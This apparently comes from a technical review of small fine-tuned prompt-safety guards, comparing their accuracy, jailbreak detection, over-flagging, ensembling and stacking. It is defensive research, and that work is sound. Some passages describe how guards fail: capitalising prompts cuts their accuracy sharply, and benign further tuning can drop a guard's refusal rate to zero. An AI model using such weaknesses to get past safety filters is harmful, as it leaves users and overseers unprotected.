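Three other datasets served as out-of-distribution tests. WildJailbreak contains synthetic requests, both plain and disguised, and ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic ones. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which gives the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that each model flagged.

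| Model and output | Tuning | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| Decoder, head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
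| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| Encoder, head | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| Ministral 8B, verdict | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B, verdict and reason | None | 77.1 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, token probabilities | None | 78.9 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the two small models scored about 50% on Aegis 2.0, no better than chance. Tuning raised their scores to between 78.0% and 84.6%, compared with 76.8% to 78.9% for the 8B model. The fully tuned encoder scored highest, 7.8 points above the 8B model's written verdict. The smaller leads are less certain because the 8B model's score changes with the wording of its instruction.

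Some of this advantage comes from learning which prompts Aegis 2.0's annotators count as unsafe. The tuned models were trained on thousands of those annotators' decisions, while the 8B's instruction defined an unsafe prompt only as one that "requests harmful content". A fuller description of the Aegis 2.0 policy might have helped the 8B, as a longer instruction helped some models in BELLS-O.

The small models learned much of this from relatively few examples. The fully tuned encoder reached 81.1% after 4,000 prompts, and the remaining 25,000 added only 3.5 points.

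### Full fine-tuning or LoRA?

With settings taken from earlier research, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points in every pair of models trained on labels alone. At least on the encoder, most of that difference came from a poorly chosen learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

Alderete and colleagues tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and chose the best on a separate set of prompts. A quarter of the original rate was best for both. It raised LoRA's accuracy on those prompts from 83.6% to 86.9%, while full fine-tuning improved only from 86.6% to 86.8%. When they repeated the main test with the new rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for LoRA's lead ran from 0 to 0.75 points, well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

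LoRA therefore needs a carefully chosen learning rate. At five times the original rate, its accuracy on the separate prompts fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. The team didn't run the full search on the decoder, but halving LoRA's rate there raised the verdict-only version's accuracy from 78.7% to 80.4%, so the learning rate probably explains at least part of the decoder's gap too.

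The choice between encoder and decoder mattered more. With full fine-tuning and a head, the encoder scored 3.9 points higher than the decoder on Aegis 2.0 and 13 points higher on WildJailbreak.

### Training a guard to give reasons

Training the LoRA decoder to give a reason after its verdict raised its score by 4.0 points, from 78.7% to 82.7%, level with full fine-tuning. The fully tuned decoder gained only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Ministral 8B wrote the reasons after seeing each prompt and its human label, so the small model was partly learning from the larger one.

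To find out why the reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues replaced them with other sentences and retrained the LoRA decoder:

| What follows the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0 | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| The reason for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| The reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
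| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Training on reasons from other prompts still produced 42% to 60% of the gain, and the rest depends on the reason fitting the prompt. The model memorised the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which that sentence contributed almost nothing to the loss, but it could never predict the mismatched reasons. The team suggests that LoRA may benefit from a training signal that doesn't run out.

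The 4-point figure is probably too high, because the verdict-only decoder had a poor learning rate. The gain is 2.3 points over the version trained at half that rate. The team didn't retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate, which might improve it too. The differences between the substitutes are also fragile, because these runs used a later version of the software, and a shift of less than half a point between versions would change how the team classified each result.

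### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which takes extra time. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that this did not improve accuracy. Na tuned the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 examples from the GuardReasoner project, once with written reasoning and once with verdicts only. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na generated the reasoning several times per input and took a majority vote, only 5% of verdicts changed, which suggests that the verdict was usually determined before the reasoning was written.

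Reasoning may also harm the ranking. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an encoder with 395 million parameters that Na trained on labels alone had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The reasoning guard's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so they do little to separate prompts at a strict threshold. The two guards also differ in architecture and pretraining, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But the result is consistent with the concern in *SIRF* that scores taken after a chain of reasoning lose information.

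The encoder's F1 also fell only slightly when it was trained on less data or on wrong labels. It scored 81.4 with a quarter of the examples and 80.6 with 30% of the training labels deliberately corrupted, compared with about 83 for the full set. Na corrupted the labels at random. Systematic mistakes, such as labelling every question about a certain drug unsafe, could do more damage because the guard can learn them as a rule.

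*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a model designed to keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out. Its teacher model, Arbiter, writes the strongest argument that a prompt is safe, the strongest argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard instead appends 32 special tokens to the prompt and processes them all in a single pass. Training teaches LR-Guard to match its internal states at those tokens to summaries of Arbiter's internal states at each stage. A second set of LoRA matrices can reconstruct the reasoning as text if an operator asks for it.

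On the same graphics card, LR-Guard reached a verdict in 0.07 seconds and Arbiter in 9.4 seconds. LR-Guard's F1 was slightly higher than Arbiter's on two of three in-domain tests and 0.2 points lower on the third. LR-Guard's hidden reasoning may still help, but this comparison can't show that. LR-Guard also trained directly on the human labels, and it has no version without the special tokens.

### Ranking prompts from other sources

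The gain on Aegis 2.0 says little about how a tuned model will rank other prompts. Alderete and colleagues calculated ROC-AUC for the four versions with a classification head and for the 8B, whose risk scores came from its token probabilities:

| Test set | Decoder, LoRA | Decoder, full | Encoder, LoRA | Encoder, full | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (in domain) | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.862 |
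| WildJailbreak | 0.560 | 0.597 | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.903 |
| ToxicChat | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.925 | 0.951 |
| OR-Bench, harmless and toxic | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.869 | 0.918 | 0.994 |

The fully tuned encoder leads the 8B by 0.065 in domain, but trails it by 0.026 on ToxicChat, 0.076 on OR-Bench and 0.130 on WildJailbreak. The LoRA decoder trails the 8B by as much as 0.343 and ranks WildJailbreak prompts only slightly better than random.

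A new threshold would therefore not solve the problem. The team set each small model's threshold to match the recall of the 8B's written verdict. Even the fully tuned encoder, the best of the four, then flagged 20.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and 30.0% in OR-Bench, while the 8B flagged 4.9% and 2.7%. The difference on ToxicChat was small. The encoder flagged 4.4% and the 8B 6.9%, but the 8B's rate includes answers that named neither label. Without those answers, the 8B flagged 3.9% and the encoder 6.4%.

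The 8B caught about 95% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, so its low false-positive rate there didn't come from rarely flagging anything. The tuned models caught between 72% and 93%. Many of them seem to react to alarming words or topics that are common in Aegis 2.0's unsafe prompts, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

Training with reasons helped the decoder more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. It raised balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak by 11 to 13 points, but this was still about nine points below the 8B's written verdict. On ToxicChat, both versions trained with reasons scored higher than the 8B. The team has no ROC-AUC for the versions that write verdicts, so part of the improvement could come from a better threshold.

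The result was different on a fourth outside test, of 15,140 posts from online forums. All four versions with a head ranked prompts about as well as the 8B or slightly better, with ROC-AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83 against 0.81. However, the labels mark whether a post is a jailbreak template, not whether it asks for something harmful, and about a third of the posts also appear in Aegis 2.0's training data.

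The tuned models became less accurate even on familiar prompts when the form changed. Putting the Aegis 2.0 test prompts in capital letters lowered the models' balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points. The two versions with reasons lost the least. A deployer could add capitalised copies to the training data or convert all prompts to lower case, but would first have to know about the weakness.

This experiment can't show which of the 8B's advantages matters most. The 8B is about twenty times larger, comes from another model family, and may have been trained on the public test sets. Isolating the effect of tuning would require tuning the 8B itself on Aegis 2.0 and comparing it with the original. A hosted frontier model might outperform the tuned models by even more than the 8B does, especially on jailbreaks, where GPT-5.2 clearly outperformed Ministral 3B in BELLS-O.

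### One recipe, three training sets

The results for LR-Guard show a similar loss in a model with 8 billion parameters. Islam and colleagues trained separate versions on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and tested each of them on all three. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three seeds and multiplied by 100:

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
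|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test set, the guard trained on data from the same source scores highest. The difference is largest on ToxicChat, where the guard trained on ToxicChat data scores 83.7 and the others score about 70. Since the base model and the method stay the same, the training data must account for these differences.

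Islam and colleagues report error rates for one seed, which help show whether a guard ranks prompts worse or just has a badly placed threshold. On ToxicChat, the guard trained on Aegis 2.0 catches almost the same share of unsafe prompts as the guard trained on ToxicChat (86% against 85%), but flags 4.4% of the safe ones instead of 1.4%. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so the extra false alarms cut precision from 83% to 60%. On WildGuardMix, the guard trained on ToxicChat misses far more unsafe prompts than the one trained on WildGuardMix, and flags slightly more safe ones. In both cases, the guard trained on a different dataset almost certainly ranks the prompts worse.

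Elsewhere, the threshold may be much of the problem. On Aegis 2.0, the guard trained on WildGuardMix catches 94% of the unsafe prompts but flags 40% of the safe ones, while the guard trained on Aegis 2.0 catches 90% and flags 16%. A deployer with some labelled traffic could use it to raise the WildGuardMix guard's threshold and recover part of the loss.

A much smaller guard also loses accuracy on data it wasn't trained on. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, an encoder with a classification head that also marks the words behind each verdict. The version with 304 million parameters scored 87.5 on Aegis 2.0 after training on it, almost the same as LR-Guard. When trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, it scored only 61.7, compared with LR-Guard's 69.3. LR-Guard leads by an average of 3.4 points across the six out-of-domain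 combinations, compared with 2.2 in domain. Size may therefore help a little more on unfamiliar prompts, but the two guards also differ in method.

LR-Guard did much better than the small Ettin models at catching jailbreaks without flagging many harmless prompts. The version trained on WildGuardMix caught 96.7% of the harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, it flagged only 4% of the safe prompts. Islam and colleagues count both tests as out of domain, which is generous for WildJailbreak because it shares an origin with WildGuardMix. Still, these results show that a guard can be tuned without becoming weak against jailbreaks or flagging every prompt with an alarming word. The choice of training data matters a great deal, and the size of the base model probably does too.

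### Flaws in Aegis 2.0

Before training, Alderete and colleagues checked the Aegis 2.0 files and found several faults that affect anyone who uses the dataset:

- The text of 990 prompts is missing and replaced by the word "REDACTED".
- Of the 1,964 test prompts, 219 also appear in the training data, and 34 of those have different labels in the two places.
- An extra training file repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts to make 5,000 examples. With it, 59% of the usable training data is unsafe, compared with 53% of the cleaned test set.
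- In the training data, 165 prompts have both labels.

The team removed the missing prompts and took the repeated ones out of the test set, but trained on the extra file as published. They suggest that its surplus of unsafe prompts may have made their models flag too many harmless ones. Such over-flagging can't be the main reason for the poor rankings, since a general tendency to flag too much would shift the scores without changing their order.

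Overlap between training and test data makes a guard look better than it is, but the effect here should be small. If a guard that is normally right 85% of the time had memorised the correct answer to all 219 repeated prompts, its accuracy on the original test set would rise by less than two points.

### A tuned guard that beats hosted models

In *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026), a small tuned guard appears to clearly outperform frontier models. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to review AI agents' actions before they happen. For each action, the guard decides whether the agent may execute it, should ask the user first, or must refuse. The team collected 9,203 reviewed actions, mostly from agents working with real office software such as file sharing and ticketing systems. Two language models labelled each action, and the team settled the disagreements and checked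 the whole test set.

| Model | Correct decisions, main test | Correct decisions, new email service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, before tuning | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Safety Sentry (4B) | 91.0% | 85.4% |

Safety Sentry also followed users' stated preferences much better than Claude Opus 4.7. On pairs of cases where a note about the user changes the right decision, Safety Sentry was correct 87.0% of the time when the note was present, and Opus 56.5%. When Chen and colleagues removed training examples with such notes, Safety Sentry's accuracy on that kind of case fell from 87.5% to 74.3%, so the skill came largely from training.

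We can't tell from these results whether Safety Sentry would rank users' prompts better than a hosted model. It classifies an agent's action, given the task and the earlier steps. Its three decisions also don't form a simple scale of risk, because "ask" often means the user's wishes are unclear, not that the action is moderately dangerous. The hosted models returned no token probabilities, so the team couldn't compare rankings.

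The main test also favours the tuned guard, which had learned from 7,767 examples labelled under the same rules, while the hosted models had an instruction but no tuning. On the email service, which the team kept out of training, the guard's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5. The percentages for that service are consistent with a test of 198 actions, so the remaining lead is about nine decisions and could easily be chance. But the guard scored 33 points higher there than before tuning, which means much of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar software.

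### When further tuning damages a guard

A deployer may want to tune an existing guard further, for example for medical or legal language. ExpGuard shows that tuning on labelled specialist prompts can help a lot. But further tuning on harmless material without safety labels can make a guard stop working.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, tuned three guards on ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard's rose from 5% to 15%, a difference of just two prompts. The team argues that guards are especially vulnerable because they concentrate their knowledge of harm in a few internal features, which further training can easily overwrite.

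The experiment is too crude to show how much ranking ability the guards lost. It identified refusals by keyword search, although guards such as Llama Guard normally write a label instead of refusing. The search couldn't classify 90% of Llama Guard's answers even before the extra tuning. A guard that has learned to write chatty answers may still have useful information about risk in its token probabilities, but Hossain and colleagues don't report ROC-AUC, which would measure this.

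Measurements of the guards' internal states suggest that the damage varied. In WildGuard, harmful and harmless prompts remained about as distinct as before, relative to the spread within each group, so the model may have kept much of its ability to rank them. In Granite Guardian, the separation fell to exactly zero on several measures. If those values are accurate, no threshold could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but so many exact zeros could also come from a numerical fault.

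General-purpose models show the same weakness. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), tuning on harmless mathematics, sentiment or programming data made two chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) limited this damage in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, reducing harmful outputs by up to 41% with carefully chosen safety examples that added only 0.05% to the training data. Hossain and colleagues instead penalized changes to the internal features that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after tuning.

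The simplest precaution when training a guard further is to include both safe and unsafe prompts, labelled as such. Training only on safe specialist questions would reward the guard for calling everything safe. The deployer should also compare ROC-AUC before and after training on both general and specialist prompts, because a guard can improve on the new subject while getting worse on others.

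## How much does averaging copies trained with different seeds add?

A seed ensemble averages the risk scores of several copies of a guard model, all tuned from the same base model on the same data but with different random seeds. Averaging cancels out mistakes that are specific to one copy, but not mistakes that all the copies share. Based on published results, a rough estimate of the gain in ROC-AUC is about 0.01 on familiar kinds of prompts, but no published study appears to have measured it directly for text guards.

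### What a seed changes

The seed is the number a computer uses to generate all the random choices in training. It determines the order of the training prompts and the starting values of any new parameters, such as those in a classification head. With LoRA, it also sets the starting values of the matrix A, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) explains. Each training step builds on the one before, so small differences at the start can lead to different verdicts on borderline prompts.

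To build a seed ensemble, a developer trains k copies with the same data and settings but different seeds, runs every prompt through all of them and averages the k scores for each prompt. The ROC-AUC of those averaged scores should be compared with the mean ROC-AUC of the single copies, because a developer who trains only once gets a random copy. The best copy on the test set is a tougher baseline, but its lead is partly luck. If five copies are equally good and their measured ROC-AUCs follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

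The developer can average the copies' probabilities or their logits, where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The choice can change the ranking. Suppose three copies give prompt A probabilities of 0.9999, 0.40 and 0.40, and all give prompt B 0.80. Averaging probabilities puts B first, by 0.80 to 0.60. Averaging logits and converting back puts A first, by 0.94 to 0.80, because one extremely confident copy outweighs the other two. Averaging probabilities limits any one copy's influence, but it also shrinks differences near 0 and 1, where a strict threshold often lies.

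*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) compares similar options for combining four versions of Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that answers multiple-choice questions. Each version was trained for a different skill. The ordinary mean of their probabilities gave 94.6% correct answers. The geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging logits when there are only two labels, gave 94.9%. This difference is too small to favour either method, so a developer should try both on labelled prompts kept out of the test.

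### The limit of averaging

Suppose a copy's score for a prompt is the average score for the prompt's class (safe or unsafe) plus two kinds of error. The first is the same in every copy and has variance s. It includes real differences between prompts, since some unsafe prompts are milder than others. The second depends on the seed, is independent between copies and has variance t. Let d be the distance between the average scores of the two classes.

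- Averaging k copies leaves the shared error unchanged and divides the variance of the seed error by k. The total variance is then s + t/k.
- If we draw one unsafe and one safe prompt at random, the difference between their scores has mean d and variance 2(s + t/k).
- ROC-AUC is the probability that this difference is positive. If the scores are normally distributed:

ROC-AUC = Φ(d / √(2(s + t/k)))

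Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As k grows, t/k goes to zero, but s remains. For illustration, take s = 0.8, t = 0.2 and a single copy with a ROC-AUC of 0.85. These are invented values, not measurements:

| Copies | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.871 |
| 10 | 0.874 |
| Unlimited | 0.877 |

Averaging five copies provides almost four fifths of the possible gain. A developer can estimate the maximum gain after training only two copies, because the correlation between the two copies' scores within one class equals s/(s + t). In the example, this correlation is 0.8. If it were 0.95, averaging more copies would raise the ROC-AUC from 0.850 to at most 0.856.

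The shared error includes everything the copies learned wrongly from the same base model, training prompts and labels. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that training more copies may reduce uncertainty in predictions more than collecting more data would. That comparison concerns random variation in the data. More prompts labelled under the same faulty policy wouldn't remove the mistakes the policy causes.

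### How much do tuned guards vary?

Alderete and colleagues' repeated training runs in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* show how much copies can differ. These are the smallest and largest standard deviations between seeds across the eight tuned versions, in percentage points:

| Measure | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0 (in domain) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak | 1.5 | 3.7 |
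| Balanced accuracy on ToxicChat | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Harmless lookalikes flagged on OR-Bench | 8.8 | 19.6 |
| Toxic prompts caught on OR-Bench | 3.7 | 15.2 |

Copies that look almost the same on familiar prompts can therefore behave very differently on harmless prompts that look dangerous. In *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), three copies of FoodGuard-4B, a food-safety guard, also differed, scoring 90.3%, 99.6% and 100% on the same attack.

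Some of this variation is avoidable. The LoRA encoder's accuracy on Aegis 2.0 ranged from 77.7% to 84.6%, but a better learning rate cut its standard deviation from 2.0 points to 0.65. Running the guard takes no more compute with a better learning rate, so developers should tune it before they consider an ensemble.

All these figures were measured at a fixed threshold, and copies that differ widely there may still rank prompts equally well. Suppose one copy scores every harmless lookalike 0.45 and every toxic prompt 0.70, while another scores them 0.55 and 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the first flags none of the lookalikes and the second flags all of them, yet both rank every toxic prompt above every lookalike.

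Scores shifted this way between datasets, not seeds, in a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, found that the classifier's average probability for real self-harm texts fell from 0.81 on their validation data to 0.27 on an outside test, where its ROC-AUC for that category was still 0.94.

An ensemble's overall score level varies less than a single copy's, so a fixed threshold has a more predictable effect. A deployer with some labelled traffic can get much of the same benefit by adjusting a single copy's threshold.

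### A rough estimate for a real guard

Alderete and colleagues don't report the correlation between copies or the ROC-AUC of individual seeds. They did retrain the LoRA encoder once with the same seed, and its verdict changed on 132 of the 1,709 test prompts (7.7%). Training with the same seed can give different results because the default graphics-card routines don't repeat every calculation exactly.

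If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the two classes, that rate and the encoder's average ROC-AUC of 0.915 imply a correlation of about 0.92, so seed error would make up about 8% of the variance. Copies with different seeds may disagree more. Two seeds of Laya differed on 9.5% of decisions, and a rate of 10% for the guard would put seed error at about 13% of the variance. With seed error between 8% and 13%, averaging five copies would raise the ROC-AUC from 0.915 to between 0.922 and 0.926, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to between 0.923 and 0.929.

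The same formula gives the seed error needed for averaging to close a gap. The fully tuned encoder ranked prompts from other datasets worse than the untuned 8-billion-parameter model. For the average of an unlimited number of encoder copies to match that model, seed error would have to be at least 24% of the variance on ToxicChat, 67% on WildJailbreak and 69% on OR-Bench. The ToxicChat figure is conceivable, since copies vary more on unfamiliar prompts. The other two would require the copies' scores to correlate at only about 0.3 within each class. Most of the encoder's errors on those prompts probably come from what it learned in training, which every copy shares.

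### Tests of averaged models

Alderete and colleagues could measure the gain from averaging without training anything new, because they saved every copy's predictions for each test prompt. Until someone does, the closest evidence comes from ensembles of slightly different guards and from other kinds of models.

Górski and colleagues averaged their Polish classifier with one or two variants trained with slightly different recipes. The best pair raised micro F1, which pools the decisions for all harm categories, from 0.929 to 0.933 on the outside test. But 97% of the texts in that test are about crime, and labeling every text as crime and nothing else would score 0.910. The average of the F1 scores for each category fell from 0.712 to 0.660, because the second model was worse on some of the rarer categories. The pair did no better than the original on three of four other public benchmarks and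 clearly worse on the fourth (0.517 against 0.562).

That result is weak evidence of how a pure seed ensemble would perform, since its copies should all be about equally good. The team also tested the pair's F1 statistically only against a rival guard's, so it is unclear whether the gain of 0.004 over the original classifier is more than chance.

Khan and colleagues compared copies that differed only in their seed. They averaged the copies' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one copy. They trained four copies with a plain recipe and three with a recipe that added training questions with renamed answer options. The table shows accuracy in percentage points, with their 95% intervals for the gain over the copies' mean accuracy.

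| Recipe and test | Copies averaged | Gain over the mean copy | Difference from the best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, general questions | 2 | +0.4 (−0.2 to 0.9) | −0.1 |
| Plain, general questions | 3 | +0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) | +0.4 |
| Plain, general questions | 4 | +0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) | −0.1 |
| Plain, multilingual questions | 4 | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | −1.8 |
| Renamed options, general questions | 2 | +1.1 (0.6 to 1.7) | +0.7 |
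| Renamed options, misleading option names | 2 | +1.6 (0.8 to 2.5) | −0.9 |

The averaged models beat the copies' mean score in every row, but only the gains for the second recipe are clearly larger than chance would explain. The averaged models beat the best copy in only two rows, so a developer who has already trained several copies could do about as well by choosing one on a validation set, if the set is large enough to identify a good copy.

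Results on a ranking measure are similar. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged the weights of four training runs of a model that orders search results. The averaged model's ranking score was higher than the runs' mean score by 0.001 on one benchmark and 0.003 on another, about as much as scores vary by chance between runs. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of three classification heads with different seeds on one shared text model raised accuracy from 92.55% to 93%. The heads shared a model, so their mistakes probably overlapped more than those of separately tuned copies would.

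### Averaging over instruction wordings

Averaging can also reduce the variation in a prompted judge's scores that comes from rewording its instruction without changing the meaning. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven open models on two safety benchmarks, using 15 versions of the same instruction. The benchmarks consist of images, or images with text, so the results may not carry over to text prompts.

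The probability of "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.30 across the 15 wordings. Averaging the 15 scores gave a lower average loss, the measure that tuning reduces, than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging three wordings gave 60% of the improvement over a typical single wording and averaging seven gave 83%, so the benefit levelled off much as the formula for seeds predicts.

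A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. With a typical wording, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, and averaging reduces the loss partly by moderating extreme probabilities. For two models, the wording with the lowest loss on the training data ranked inputs worse than chance. The 15-wording score had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.731 across the models and benchmarks, so much of the error was evidently common to all the wordings.

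Labelled examples made a single wording more competitive with the average. Weng and colleagues used the examples to choose the best wording and correct its probabilities, and they applied the same kind of correction to the average. On the benchmark that supplied the examples, the single wording had lower loss for all seven models. On the other benchmark, the average did better for six of the seven. Averaging may therefore be most useful when the deployer's traffic differs from the labelled data.

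Trained text guards have less to gain from averaging over instruction wordings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guards with seven instruction templates. Accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for the 8B Qwen3Guard and 1.2 for Granite Guardian, but by 20.7 for the 2B ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard's accuracy also fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. Since wording affects Qwen3Guard's accuracy so little, averaging over wordings would hardly reduce that drop.

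### Several copies or one larger guard?

An ensemble of k copies needs k times as much computation per prompt as one copy. Liu and colleagues measured about 33 milliseconds per input for the 0.6B Qwen3Guard, 54 for the 4B and 64 for the 8B. Two 0.6B copies run one after the other would take about 66 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 8B, and five would take about 166. In loose mode, the F1 on prompts was 80.7 for the 0.6B guard and 83.7 for both larger ones. If the guard runs on one graphics card and must answer quickly, the 4B model is therefore the better choice unless averaging two 0.6B copies adds more than three points of F1, which is unlikely given the results above.

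The comparison is closer for a service with enough traffic to keep its hardware busy. Computation then depends mainly on the number of parameters, and five 0.6B copies have 3 billion in total, fewer than the 4B guard. Memory needn't be an obstacle, since the copies can share one base model and each copy's LoRA matrices in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* were about 2% of the base model's size. Each copy still needs its own pass through the network, because its matrices change the calculation in every layer.

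The 30 encoder runs took 7.1 hours of GPU time, including tests, or about 14 minutes per copy. At the project's average price, five copies would cost about a dollar.

Averaging weights avoids the extra compute of running several copies, but the copies must be similar enough to merge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that merging separately pretrained models gave results close to random, but that in continued pretraining, merging slightly outperformed ordinary ensembles. The copies of Laya all started from one complete model, whereas a new guard's classification head usually starts from different random values in each copy. A developer who plans to merge should give every head the same starting values and vary only the order of the training data. With LoRA, the developer should average the products BA, because averaging A and B separately gives a different update.

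## Can a fitted combination of different guards close the gap?

Combining small guards can narrow the gap to a hosted model if the guards are about equally good and make different mistakes. Published tests suggest such combinations are hard to find. Most of the combinations tested improved little on their best member, and many did worse. In the most detailed test, which used images with text, fitted weights did no better than a plain average.

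### Stacking step by step

A fitted stack is a second model that turns the risk scores of several guards into one. David Wolpert introduced the method in 1992 as stacked generalization. With logistic regression as the second model, a developer follows these steps:

1. Collect labelled prompts and set some aside as a test set that plays no part in the later fitting.
2. Run every guard on the remaining prompts and record its risk score p.
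3. Convert each score to a logit, z = log(p/(1 − p)), after capping p at 0.001 and 0.999 so that no logit is infinite.
4. Fit the numbers b and w₁ to wₖ to the labels, so that the combined risk score is σ(b + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ). The function σ turns the sum back into a probability.
5. Measure ROC-AUC on the test set, alongside each guard's own ROC-AUC and that of a plain average.

Suppose guard A scores a prompt 0.9 and guard B scores it 0.3, which correspond to logits of 2.20 and −0.85. With b = 0 and weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the weighted sum of the logits is 1.33 and the combined score is 0.79. Changing b moves every prompt's combined logit by the same amount, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking. With two guards and positive weights, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights.

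In step 2, the regression gives a guard too much weight if the developer has also tuned that guard on the labelled prompts. The guard has partly memorised the labels, so it looks more accurate on those prompts than it will be on new ones. The developer can avoid this by using out-of-fold scores. This means dividing the prompts into five parts, tuning a copy of the guard on four and using it to score the fifth, then repeating this until every prompt has a score from a copy that wasn't tuned on it. A final copy, tuned on all five parts, then scores the test set.

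### Averages, votes and routers

A plain average of the guards' scores needs no labelled data to set its weights. It works best when the scores have a similar spread, because a guard whose scores vary more has more influence on the ranking. Developers can correct for differences in spread by rescaling each guard's scores using unlabelled traffic.

A majority vote discards most of the information in the scores. Three guards that each vote "safe" or "unsafe" can produce only four totals, so many prompts tie. The vote also depends on each guard's threshold. If two of the three flag too many safe prompts, they outvote the third even when it ranks prompts better.

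A learned router chooses which guards should score a prompt. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes several designs that assign conversations to six safety domains. The simplest finds the most similar training conversations and uses their domains. Another trains a small neural network on a numerical representation of the text. Routing makes sense when guards specialize in different domains, such as medicine and fraud. But it can damage a ranking even when the router chooses the right guard for every prompt. If the medical guard gives its safe prompts 0.6 and the fraud guard gives its unsafe prompts 0.5, the combined list is in the wrong order, although each guard may rank its own prompts perfectly. The developer therefore has to put the guards' scores on a common scale before combining them.

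### Why the guards must make different mistakes

Take two equally good guards whose scores are normally distributed within each class with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the average scores for safe and unsafe prompts, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two guards' errors. Averaging the scores leaves the distance between the classes unchanged but multiplies the variance within each class by (1 + r)/2. The separation therefore grows by a factor of √(2/(1 + r)). Since ROC-AUC is Φ(d/√2) for a single guard, it becomes:

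ROC-AUC of the average = Φ((d/√2) × √(2/(1 + r)))

These are illustrative results for two guards that each have a ROC-AUC of 0.85:

| Correlation of errors | ROC-AUC of the average |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.850 |
| 0.8 | 0.863 |
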